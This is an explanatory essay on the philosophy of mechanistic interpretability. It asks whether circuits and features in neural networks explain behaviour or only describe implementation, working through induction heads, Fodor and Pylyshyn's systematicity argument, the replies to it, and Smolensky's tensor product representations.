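# Does mechanistic interpretability explain neural networks, or only describe how they are implemented?

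## What do circuits and features describe, and what would count as "only implementation"?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained neural network's internals how it produces its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the program it runs. Training sets the numbers inside the network, billions of them in a large model, and people have to discover afterwards what those numbers compute together.

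A researcher can read every number in a neural network exactly, change any of them and run the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the situation of a biologist who already knows the reactions in every cell of the body. Researchers still lack understanding, which they mostly try to supply by describing features and circuits, but there is an old doubt about whether such descriptions explain anything. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, stated it most sharply in 1988, when they argued that neural networks either fail to explain the systematic character of thought or merely implement a symbolic system that explains it. How much force this argument has against present-day work depends on what "implement" means and what features and circuits are.

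### The parts of a transformer

Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, so they depend on what the input is. The model computes them in a stack of layers, each working on the results of the layers before it.

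For each token the model carries a long list of numbers, a vector, up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The vector at the top of the stack is therefore a sum:

final vector = starting vector for the token + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added

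Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, regard this additivity as central, because it lets a researcher ask how much each component contributed. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum a little. Most analyses fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, often by setting the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head distributes its attention over that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from each in proportion to the attention it receives, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues show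 that where a head gathers information from and what it copies are separable and depend on different weight matrices.

### Features and directions

Early researchers tried to interpret single activations, or "neurons". They turned to features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents internally, such as that a sentence is in French or that a request should be refused.

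Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" for both a property and the internal state that represents it. Philosophers distinguish these as the content and the vehicle of a representation. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure among the activations, which is the vehicle. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property and to call what carries it a direction. Which properties a model represents is a separate question from the form in which it stores them, and only the question about storage sounds like one about implementation.

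Why "direction"? The activations at one place in the network are a list of d numbers, so they pick out a point in a space of d dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a fixed direction φ in that space. To measure how strongly the feature is present in an activation vector h, a researcher takes the projection φᵀh, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. To strengthen the feature, the researcher adds a multiple of φ to h and lets the rest of the network run. On the strong version of the hypothesis every feature works this way, and an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

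h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each α is the strength of one feature on the present input. On the weak version only some features do. Barez and colleagues find real support for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a single direction can steer a model's behaviour. They also list enough counterexamples, among them features spread over several interacting subspaces, to treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. A companion idea, superposition, is that networks pack in more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. That would account for the neurons with several unrelated meanings, though it too remains a hypothesis for large language models.

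Being able to read a property off a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. Researchers therefore also intervene, changing an internal state and observing the effect on the output. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, pushing a feature's direction up or down must change the behaviour associated with the feature. Passing this test does not show that the direction accounts for all of the behaviour. Their example is a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Other, undiscovered structures in the same model may also contribute to refusal.

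### A circuit: the induction head

A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. In the standard small example, the behaviour is repetition. If token B came right after token A earlier in a text, transformers tend to raise the probability of B when A appears again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favour "sat".

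Elhage and colleagues traced this ability in toy transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit as a pair of heads in different layers. At every position, the earlier head copies in information about the previous token. The stream at "sat" then holds the information that the current token is "sat" and the previous one was "cat". The later head is the induction head proper. At the second "cat", it compares the current token with these records of previous tokens, attends to the position whose previous token was also "cat", and copies the token there towards the output, which raises the probability of "sat".

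The earlier head has to run first, because otherwise the position of "sat" would hold no information about "cat" and the induction head would have nothing to match. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models amounted to tables of statistics over pairs and triples of tokens, whereas the two-head circuit follows a rule that holds for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a table of which words usually go together would be useless.

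The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as the text before a token gets longer) is direct for small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the heads in a running model, in-context learning fell sharply. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different stage of training, the jump in in-context learning shifted to that stage too. For large models with MLPs, the claim that these heads account for most in-context learning rests mainly on correlations, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. Because weights in large models are hard to analyse, they identify an induction head by whether it attends to the right place in the repeated random text and raises the probability of the right token. A head in a large model can therefore count as an induction head before anyone has checked that it uses the two-step mechanism.

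### Marr's levels, and where a circuit belongs

People who want to separate the "implementation" in such a story from the rest usually turn to David Marr, a neuroscientist who in 1982 distinguished three levels of analysis for information-processing systems. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. At the level of computation, the register adds. At the level of algorithm and representation, it might use decimal numerals and add the last digits first, carrying where needed; with binary or Roman numerals the steps would differ. At the level of hardware, there may be mechanical parts or silicon. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) adds that Marr wanted the level of computation to cover both which function the system computes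 and why it computes that function, given its surroundings. A cash register, for example, adds because a customer owes the sum of the prices.

For the induction head, the computation is predicting the next token in text where sequences tend to recur. The algorithm is to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Researchers disagree about which level the two heads belong to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the network's matrix multiplications at the level of implementation, along with the chips that run them, and want interpretability to find the algorithm. He et al. also place circuits, heads and individual units at that level. They count "the model locates the subject of the sentence, determines its number and then picks the matching verb" as a claim about the algorithm, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" as a claim about implementation.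 By that standard, most circuit papers make both kinds of claim, often in the same sentence.

### Three meanings of "implementation"

Part of this disagreement is verbal. The word can refer to

- the physical chips that run the network;
- the forward-pass trace, which is the complete record of the network's arithmetic on one input;
- the realisation of some more abstract algorithm, meaning the particular way in which this network carries out steps that another system could carry out differently.

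Circuit accounts describe the network rather than the chips it runs on. The account of the induction head, for example, refers to tokens, layers and heads, not transistors. It stays true if an engineer moves the weights to another make of processor, apart from small rounding differences. Anyone who uses "only implementation" to mean hardware is therefore wrong about what the field produces.

The trace is a closer match, because everything in a circuit account concerns quantities that appear in traces. But a trace covers one input, whereas the induction account covers every A and B and leaves out almost all of the numbers. A sceptic can reasonably dispute whether the account is more than a labelled selection from many traces. The sceptic would accept that "the earlier head copies the previous token" is true, but regard it as just a tidy way of reporting arithmetic.

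A sceptic on the opposite side grants that the network runs an algorithm, but holds that the algorithm alone explains the behaviour and the circuit merely realises it. A few lines of ordinary code can implement the rule "Find the last time this token appeared and predict what followed it". If that rule already explains the behaviour, the details about the heads seem to add nothing to the explanation, and the circuit is a mere implementation in the sense of the 1988 argument.

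Bechtel and Shagrir give a good reason to take the abstract description seriously. In their example from cell biology, gene regulation often involves two components that inhibit each other. The biologist John Tyson and his collaborators modelled this pattern and found that, over a broad range of parameter values, it behaves as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has dropped well below that level. It matters little which molecules the two components are. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that without such design principles, scientists could do no more than simulate all the parts of each new mechanism.

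But the sceptic needs more than that. They also hold that each of Marr's levels, including implementation, contributes something the others lack. The induction head seems to be a small example of this. The account of the two heads leads us to expect that one-layer transformers lack the ability, which we would not expect from the few lines of code.

Realisation is also relative. The two heads realise the induction rule, matrix multiplications realise the heads, and chips realise the multiplications. Williams and colleagues make the same point about brains. A neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level and a mechanism made of ion channels at the level below. They conclude that no single level is uniquely the mechanism. So the claim that a circuit is only implementation is incomplete until someone names the algorithm it implements and gives reasons to think the network runs that algorithm.

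### The straightforward explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the worry about traces by observing that every neural network automatically has at least one explanation. If a network f gives output y for input x, the full trace of f(x) is what they call the straightforward explanation. It is a formal proof that f(x) = y, since each line follows from earlier ones by arithmetic. It also includes every cause of the output and invents none.

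A toy network shows what is wrong with it. The network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units. One unit computes a − b and the other b − a, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is their sum. For inputs 7 and 4, the first unit computes 7 − 4 = 3 and keeps it, the second computes 4 − 7 = −3 and replaces it with 0, and the output is 3 + 0 = 3. This trace proves that the output is 3, but it doesn't include the fact that the network computes the distance between two numbers, or that swapping the inputs would make no difference. A reader can still spot the pattern when there are only two hidden units. But in a model with 50 layers and 10,000 numbers per token in the residual stream, a 500-token prompt produces 250 million numbers in that stream, too many for anyone to find a pattern by reading them.

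Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that straightforward explanations are typically neither concise nor illuminating. On the view they favour, understanding data is partly a matter of compressing it, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. But they concede that a zip file, though shorter than the original, need not be any easier to understand. An explanation has to discard most of the trace, and discard the right parts. They want to explain how a network generalises, and the trace of a single input is little use for that.

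The sceptic could supply more traces, since anyone who has the weights can compute the trace for any input. These traces predict the network's outputs perfectly. No circuit account can do better, and most will do worse, so predictive accuracy cannot be what distinguishes an explanation from the arithmetic. The induction account contains far less than the traces it summarises, yet it seems to give a reader something they do not. This leaves the question of what an account must add to the trace in order to explain.

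## What is the systematicity argument, and why does it end in "mere implementation"?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why some mental abilities always come together, so that nobody has one and lacks the other. No collection of traces could explain this. Traces can show that a particular network has all the abilities in such a group, but not why every mind that has one of them should have the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Transformers are much larger descendants of those networks.

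### Two machines that infer A from "A and B"

Both sides believed in internal states that represent the world, and for Fodor and Pylyshyn, any level of description at which states represent something is a cognitive level. The two sides disagreed about how these states relate to one another.

In a classical architecture, complex representations contain simpler ones as constituents, and the content of the whole depends on the contents of the parts and their arrangement. The processes that work on these representations must also be sensitive to that structure, so storing structured expressions is not enough.

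To show the difference, Fodor and Pylyshyn describe two machines that infer A from A&B. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P, and the same operation works for A&B, C&D and conjunctions whose parts are themselves long formulas. The connectionist machine has a node that stands for A&B, connected to another node that stands for A. Exciting the first node excites the second, but the A node is not part of the A&B node. The label "A&B" is only a note for the reader, and the machine would make the same transitions if somebody relabelled the nodes.

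They add that nothing changes if each "node" is really a pattern over many units. A pattern has physical parts, but those parts need not represent anything by themselves, whereas a constituent must. This holds for some patterns but perhaps not for all, and Chalmers later attacked the argument on this point.

### The argument in steps

People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". If they had learned English from an enormous phrase book, this would be a coincidence. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. People do learn vocabulary somewhat like this, and can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", but they don't learn grammar this way.

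Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same claim about thought, including the thought of animals without language. They doubt that anyone will find an animal that can learn to pick a picture of a square larger than a triangle but can never learn to pick one of a triangle larger than a square. They offer this as a bet about animals, but they think no one can plausibly deny that human thought is systematic.

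With R for a relation such as "loves", the argument goes like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think aRb can also think bRa.
2. This is a law-like fact about minds and no accident, so a theory of cognitive architecture must explain why minds with such gaps do not occur.
3. A classical architecture explains it. The thoughts aRb and bRa share their constituents, and a mind that can combine a, R and b in one order has what it needs for the other.
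4. A network as such does not explain it. Its representations are atoms with only causal connections between them, so a node for aRb can exist without a node for bRa.
5. A network theory could explain systematicity by giving its networks constituents and processes sensitive to structure. But a network like that implements a classical architecture.
6. So network theories either fail to explain systematicity or describe the implementation of the classical system that explains it.

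Step 3 needs the further assumption that "loves" contributes the same content to both thoughts. Words in idioms don't contribute their usual content, so knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

A connectionist might try to avoid step 4 by stipulating that brains contain only networks with a bRa node for every aRb node. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the connectionist must then name a mechanism that enforces this, and that the only known one is classical architecture. Because this reply appeals only to known mechanisms, the argument is an inference to the best available explanation, and a better proposal could overturn it. *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* also classifies it this way, and counts an explanation as better if it is simpler and freer of ad hoc assumptions.

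Two similar arguments accompany the systematicity argument. The older one, from productivity, is that there seems to be no limit to the number of sentences a person could in principle understand, and a finite mind can only manage that by building them out of parts. Connectionists could reject the claim about what people can do in principle. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed to the trouble everyone has with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The systematicity argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming anything about infinity, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rely on it more. The other argument is from inferential coherence. People who infer P from P&Q&R also infer it from P&Q, but an engineer could build a network that simplifies conjunctions with three or five members and fails on those with two or four.

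### A language with four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reduce the argument to a very small case. Imagine a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences:

aRa, aRb, bRa, bRb

The easiest way to build a speaker is to use a lookup table with four entries. For such a small language, this is probably also the most efficient. A speaker with this table makes no mistakes.

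Suppose that every mind in the population has all four sentences. The table doesn't explain why. A table without bRa would still work with its three remaining entries. There are sixteen possible lists of these sentences, counting the empty one, and nothing about being a list makes the full one more likely. If instead the language has two names and a relation, and either name can go in either position, that explains why there are exactly four sentences. If the speakers then learn a third name, c, the symbolic account predicts that they gain five sentences at once (aRc, bRc, cRa, cRb and cRc). Speakers who use a table would have to add them one by one and could stop at any point.

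The argument is about explanation, and both sides agree that networks can behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a connectionist can model a mind whose inferences are coherent, but they object that a connectionist can model a mind full of gaps just as easily. A network that gets all four sentences right therefore doesn't answer their objection. Goodale and Mascarenhas go on to test whether one trained network behaves systematically, but they treat that as a separate question.

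They also allow that the speakers might have a list of four unanalysed expressions in their heads, with the symbolic account true at some other level. This seems to concede too much. If each head contains only a list, then names and relations play no part in producing the sentences, and something else must have made every list complete, perhaps the way the speakers learned them. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept this, because they take the symbols to be physical structures in the brain whose arrangement causes the behaviour. The looser version is easier to defend, but it allows that systematicity might be explained by a mind's history.

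### Fail to explain, or implement

On one horn of the dilemma, connectionists keep representations without structure and leave systematicity unexplained. They could instead accept structured representations but hold that thoughts follow one another by association, much as David Hume believed. Fodor and Pylyshyn think this would still not explain why people's inferences follow the structure of their thoughts, because association depends on how often things have occurred together, not on structure.

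Connectionists can instead say that the network implements a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection to this. They compare the brain to a VAX, a computer of the time. An engineer can correctly describe a VAX as a network of elements that pass on excitation and switch at a threshold, but at the level where it handles representations, it is still a conventional symbol-processing machine. The brain may be similar, and connectionists may have described its wiring correctly.

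Implementation is "mere" because, when a computer program is offered as a model of the mind, only its algorithm and representations count as the psychological hypothesis. The properties of the machine running it are irrelevant, which is what teachers tell students who object that computers never get bored or forget. By the same rule, if a network realises a classical algorithm, its units and weights are no more a theory of thinking than the biochemistry underneath them is. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that implementation goes "all the way down" to quantum mechanics, where nobody looks for an account of reasoning. They leave connectionists one way out, which is to claim only part of the mind, such as whatever consists in drawing statistical inferences.

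Fodor and Pylyshyn count any theory about how representational states are related as a theory of cognition, though it may be a bad one. They therefore say that most connectionist models of their day were not theories of implementation, because the modellers had assigned contents to the units. By this criterion, an account of what the directions in a network represent would also be cognitive, whereas He and colleagues place claims of that kind at the level of implementation.

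### Does classical architecture explain it?

The philosopher Ken Aizawa has attacked step 3, which looks like the safest part of the argument, by applying the standard in step 2 to classical theory. He argues that if a network theory fails because some networks have gaps, then classical theory should fail too, because some classical systems have gaps.

Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, illustrate the objection with a pair of grammars for "John loves Mary" and its relatives. For the four-sentence language, such a pair could look like this:

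- Grammar 1: a sentence is *name R name*; a name is *a* or *b*.
- Grammar 2: a sentence is *a R name* or *name R b*; a name is *a* or *b*.

Grammar 1 generates aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Grammar 2 generates all of these except bRa. Both build sentences from constituents, and processes sensitive to structure could work on the output of either. So a mind with Grammar 2 would be classical but not systematic. Someone who wants to explain why all minds are systematic has to add that minds always have grammars like Grammar 1 and never like Grammar 2.

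To judge whether this addition is legitimate, Aizawa compares it with Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre. Mars sometimes appears from the Earth to move backwards, and Ptolemaic astronomers accommodated this with epicycles, small circles that ride on larger ones. Epicycles fit the data, but there was no other reason to believe in them. If the planets circle the Sun, the backward motion follows from the positions of the Earth and Mars. Phillips and Wilson draw on this comparison to describe an ad hoc assumption as one that is unconnected to the core of the theory, is made only to fit the data, and can't be confirmed except by confirming the theory as a whole.

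Robert Hadley had also noticed that the two sides were in the same position, but he concluded that both explain systematicity, because either theory makes it necessary given suitable extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, disagrees. He thinks a theory doesn't explain systematicity if it needs arbitrary hypotheses to make it necessary, and that both sides depend on such hypotheses.

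Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that classical systems are systematic "by default". A symbolic system can be built with a gap, as in their example, where names are divided into two classes and only one class may fill the first position. But this extra distinction makes the system more complex, and someone would need a special reason to add it. A network, by contrast, needs extra work to be systematic.

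That is right about Grammar 2, which has one more rule than Grammar 1, but not about every gap. A grammar that defines a sentence as *name R a* is as short as Grammar 1 and generates bRa without aRb. To exclude it, a classicist has to assume that rules apply to whole categories, such as "name", and that the same category fills both positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn assume this for English, where noun phrases can come before or after the verb. They cite work by Steven Pinker in which children never seem to go through a stage where they treat the two positions differently. But this is more evidence that speakers are systematic, which is what needed explaining.

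The default reply is still right that a single general assumption about categories excludes every such gap at once. With a hundred names, Grammar 1 would need a hundred and one rules (one for sentences and one for each name) to cover ten thousand sentences, while a list would need ten thousand entries, any of which could be missing. This makes the classical account much better than the list, but contrary to step 3 as stated, systematicity still doesn't follow from classical architecture alone.

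### A repair from category theory

Phillips and Wilson looked for a theory that would entail the complete set of sentences without anyone having to pick the right grammar. They used category theory, the branch of mathematics that characterises structures by the maps between them.

Let A be the set of possible lovers and B the set of possible loved ones, so that each contains John and Mary. A product of A and B is a set P with two maps, p₁ from P to A and p₂ from P to B, that meets the following condition. Take any set Z of inputs, with a map f from Z to A and a map g from Z to B. Then there is exactly one map u from Z to P such that, for every z in Z,

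p₁(u(z)) = f(z) and p₂(u(z)) = g(z).

Here Z is the set of propositions that a mind takes in, f maps each proposition to the lover, and g maps it to the loved one. The map u encodes the proposition, and p₁ recovers the lover from the code. The set of all four pairs meets the condition, but a set without the pair (Mary, John) doesn't, because it has no code for "Mary loves John". Grammar 2 therefore doesn't yield a product.

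Two choices remain arbitrary. P can be any four objects, even the numbers 1 to 4, as long as the two maps are right, so the codes may have nothing to do with the contents of "John" and "Mary". The pairs can also be in either order, and a mind that mixed the two orders might correctly take John to be the lover in "John loves Mary" and then wrongly take him to be the lover in "Mary loves John". Phillips and Wilson use an adjunction to deal with both problems. An adjunction is a relation between two ways of constructing objects. Here, one construction makes pairs from their members and the other makes two copies of an object. Only one way of encoding propositions meets the condition that links the constructions, so if a mind can represent "John loves Mary" and infer who the lover is, the same maps let it do both for the other three propositions.

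The product guarantees only that no pair is missing relative to A and B. If B contained only John, the product would have two pairs and still be complete, and a mind that used it could think that Mary loves John but not that John loves Mary. To rule this out, the explanation must assume that the same individuals belong to both sets, as the classicist also had to. Phillips and Wilson acknowledge this assumption but deny that it is ad hoc in their theory. A critic could also ask why brains should realise adjunctions at all.

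Even if the repair succeeds, it doesn't clearly support the classical side. Goodale and Mascarenhas treat a later version of it as an upgrade to the symbolic view. But the 2010 paper presents it as an alternative to both views, and notes that both a suitable grammar and a network that multiplies vectors can realise a product.

### Does the argument condemn its own favourite networks?

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, criticized the other half of the argument. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) observes that Fodor and Pylyshyn first consider networks with one node per concept, find that these cannot combine meanings, and then say that spreading a concept over many units makes no difference. These two cases cover every network, so if the reasoning is sound, no network can have representations with compositional meaning. But engineers can build a network that implements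 a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can handle compositional language. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves recommend networks of this kind, yet Chalmers finds nothing in their argument that exempts them. He compares this to a scientist who proves that life could not have arisen on any planet and, when reminded of the Earth, says that she has at least proved it for all the others.

One reply is that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic but deny that being a network explains why it is. A network that implements a classical machine is systematic because of the machine it implements. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already made this argument in 1990 against Paul Smolensky, who had proposed a way to encode structure in vectors. They argued that showing systematicity to be possible was beside the point, because Smolensky had to explain how it could be a law. An engineer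 can wire a network so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but could just as well tie aRb to some unrelated thought.

The reply answers the charge that the argument proves too much, but the original text only partly supports the reply. Some passages allow for systematic networks, while another says flatly that "the mind cannot be, in its general structure, a Connectionist network". Moreover, if the question is what an architecture guarantees *as such*, Aizawa can fairly ask it about classical architecture too, and Grammar 2 shows that classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either.

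It also leaves step 5 without much support, since it is unclear why a network with constituents and structure-sensitive processes would have to be classical. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists were already trying to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Chalmers considers a version of the argument on which only classical constituents can support compositional meaning. That version exempts the right networks, but he says it assumes what it should prove.

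Chalmers also ran an experiment with 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress sentences into patterns over 13 units, from which it could recover the originals. A second network learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive counterpart. After training on 75 pairs, it transformed all 50 of the remaining active sentences correctly, and the reverse transformation worked equally well. The second network never extracted "John" or "Michael" as separate items, which a classical program would do.

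This is a small result. Each position had five possible words, and training covered 75 of the 125 combinations, so the network had almost certainly been trained on every word in every position. The result shows that a network can respond to structure without first taking a representation apart, which casts doubt on step 5, but it doesn't explain why minds have to be systematic. People also disagree about what such cases prove. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including this kind.

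Chalmers thinks Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for a law rests on the wrong comparison. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. He would ask instead whether minds would still turn out systematic if they developed in somewhat different surroundings. A complete connectionist theory would therefore have to identify a property that makes a network systematic and explain why development reliably produces networks with that property. He thought connectionists had done the first but not the second.

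The challenge seems to survive in this form, and it applies to classicists too. A grammar without gaps is such a property, but classicists also need to explain why every mind ends up with one. Saying that a mind is classical, or that it is a network, doesn't explain this.

The implementation horn is still right that if a network realises a classical system, and that system explains why certain abilities come together, then the explanation belongs to the classical system. It doesn't follow that the network is a mere implementation in everything else it does. Chalmers imagines two behaviourists who tell the first cognitive scientists that they must either ignore conditioning or admit that they are only implementing behaviourism. Any full theory of the mind has to account for conditioning, but conditioning is a small part of what minds do. A network could likewise implement a classical account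 of sentence structure and still categorise, remember and control movement in ways that no classical account describes.

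## Can a network have constituents without storing symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network implements a classical architecture if its representations have constituents and its processes respond to them. This is hard to dispute if having a constituent means storing it, as a computer stores "Ann" at one address and "Bill" at another. In the late 1980s Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, worked out how a network could represent "Ann loves Bill" with one pattern of activity in which neither name has its own location. The two sides disagreed about whether such a pattern has constituents, and whether a network that uses it is classical.

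Cognitive scientists call the underlying difficulty the binding problem. Suppose a network has a vector for each word and represents a sentence by adding the vectors. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use this pair to show that the linear representation hypothesis, read as a plain sum of word features, cannot account for word order.

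One possible solution is to give each position its own group of units. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time, each through its own pool of units. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, objects that these pools are registers, like those in an ordinary computer. He wanted both the positions and their contents to be spread over many units. Another possible solution is to use one vector for "cats as chasers" and a second for "cats as chased". But if the two vectors are unrelated, "cats" is not a constituent of either, just as A is not a constituent of the node labelled A&B.

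### Multiplying names by roles

Smolensky's solution treats a structure as a set of fillers (here, Ann and Bill), each paired with a role (the agent, who loves, and the patient, whom the agent loves). Fillers and roles all have vectors. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. Adding up the results for all the pairs gives the tensor product representation of the whole:

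code = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + …

Let Ann = (1, 0), Bill = (0, 1), agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1). Each product is then a grid of four numbers, which four units can represent with their activity levels.

| | top row | bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ⊗ agent | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Bill ⊗ patient | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| **"Ann loves Bill"** | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Bill ⊗ agent | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
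| Ann ⊗ patient | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| **"Bill loves Ann"** | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The two sentences contain the same names and the same roles but get different codes. ("Loves" is left out to keep the grid small. A third role for the verb would need role vectors with at least three numbers.)

To find out who the agent is, a network multiplies the grid by an unbinding vector, or dual vector. The unbinding vector for a role gives 1 when multiplied by that role's own vector and 0 when multiplied by any other role's. For the agent it is (0.5, 0.5), because (1, 1) gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and (1, −1) gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Applied to "Ann loves Bill", it gives

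top row: 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1
bottom row: 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0

The result is (1, 0), which is Ann. The same vector returns Bill when applied to "Bill loves Ann", and (0.5, −0.5) returns the patient in either sentence. This works whichever names are involved, because everything bound to another role contributes zero. Unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). McCoy and colleagues add that it can still be very accurate when they are not.

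The scheme also extends to nested structures, because a filler can itself be a tensor product. For example, the code for "Ann loves Bill" can fill one of the roles in the code for "Carol knows that Ann loves Bill." A network of fixed size can't hold ever larger structures perfectly, but Smolensky shows that its accuracy declines gradually once it is full.

Chalmers explains why tensor products avoid the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in networks with one node per concept. Those networks switch on the same nodes, for "girl", "loves" and "John", whether the girl loves John or John loves the girl. In a tensor product, a concept's contribution depends on its role. Ann, for example, adds (1, 1) to the top row as agent and (1, −1) as patient.

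In this approach, Smolensky took symbolic descriptions of the information seriously but wanted the processing done by many soft constraints working in parallel, which symbolic rules could only approximate. He didn't see the approach as a way to run classical programs on networks. He thought a network that merely implemented a symbolic system would be faster and tolerate more damage, but be just as brittle.

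### Present or only recoverable?

In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin published a criticism of Smolensky's first papers on the scheme. Their paper, reprinted as Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, presents him with the dilemma from 1988.

Fodor and McLaughlin also deny that Smolensky's vectors have real constituents. A classical constituent is present whenever the whole expression is. Anyone who writes "John loves the girl" has also written "the girl", and a machine that reads the sentence can respond to those words because they are there. A vector's components need not be present when the vector is. They can be recovered with the right arithmetic, but Fodor and McLaughlin hold that constituents must have effects and that a component that is only recoverable can't cause anything.

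The grids above make this objection look weaker than it is, because with Ann = (1, 0) the top row belongs to Ann alone. Suppose instead that Ann = (1, 1) and Bill = (1, −1), with the roles as before. "Ann as agent" now puts a 1 on all four units, "Bill as patient" adds 1 and −1 to the top row and −1 and 1 to the bottom one, and "Ann loves Bill" becomes

(2, 0)
(0, 2)

Unbinding the agent still returns (1, 1), the vector for Ann. But no unit or group of units shows the pattern for Ann as agent, and two of the units are at zero because the two contributions cancel there. The grid doesn't even determine what its parts are, since it is also the sum of (2, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0, 2) ⊗ (0, 1).

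This is a correct description of the vector, but I doubt that it settles the question about causes.

The activities of all four units are present and have effects. Replacing Ann with Bill as the agent changes the grid and the output of any later unit that unbinds the agent. The right decomposition depends on the weights that read the grid, much as which marks on a tape count as an expression depends on the machine that reads the tape.

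Whether constituents are present or only recoverable can also depend on the choice of coordinates. If agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), the left column of the grid holds the agent's name and the right column holds the patient's, as in NETtalk's pools, and anyone would count the names as present. Multiplying the spread-out grid by a single fixed matrix produces this one, and a network layer typically begins with such a multiplication. It would be odd if that multiplication gave a system constituents it had lacked before.

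In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished concatenative from functional compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, the representations of the parts appear inside the representation of the whole, as words do in a written sentence. Functional compositionality requires only reliable, general procedures for getting from the parts to the whole and back again. The logician Kurt Gödel's method of coding formulas as numbers is functional. For example, suppose Ann is 1, Bill is 3, and "x loves y" is coded as 2ˣ × 3ʸ. "Ann loves Bill" is then 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "Bill loves Ann" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Neither 1 nor 3 appears in "54", but we can recover both by counting how many times 54 can be divided by 2 and by 3.

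Functional compositionality alone doesn't distinguish a connectionist network from a classical system. A network that always unpacked its codes before using them would be handling symbols stored in an unusual format, and Chalmers agrees that it would implement a classical system. His own network therefore had to turn coded active sentences into coded passive ones without unpacking them.

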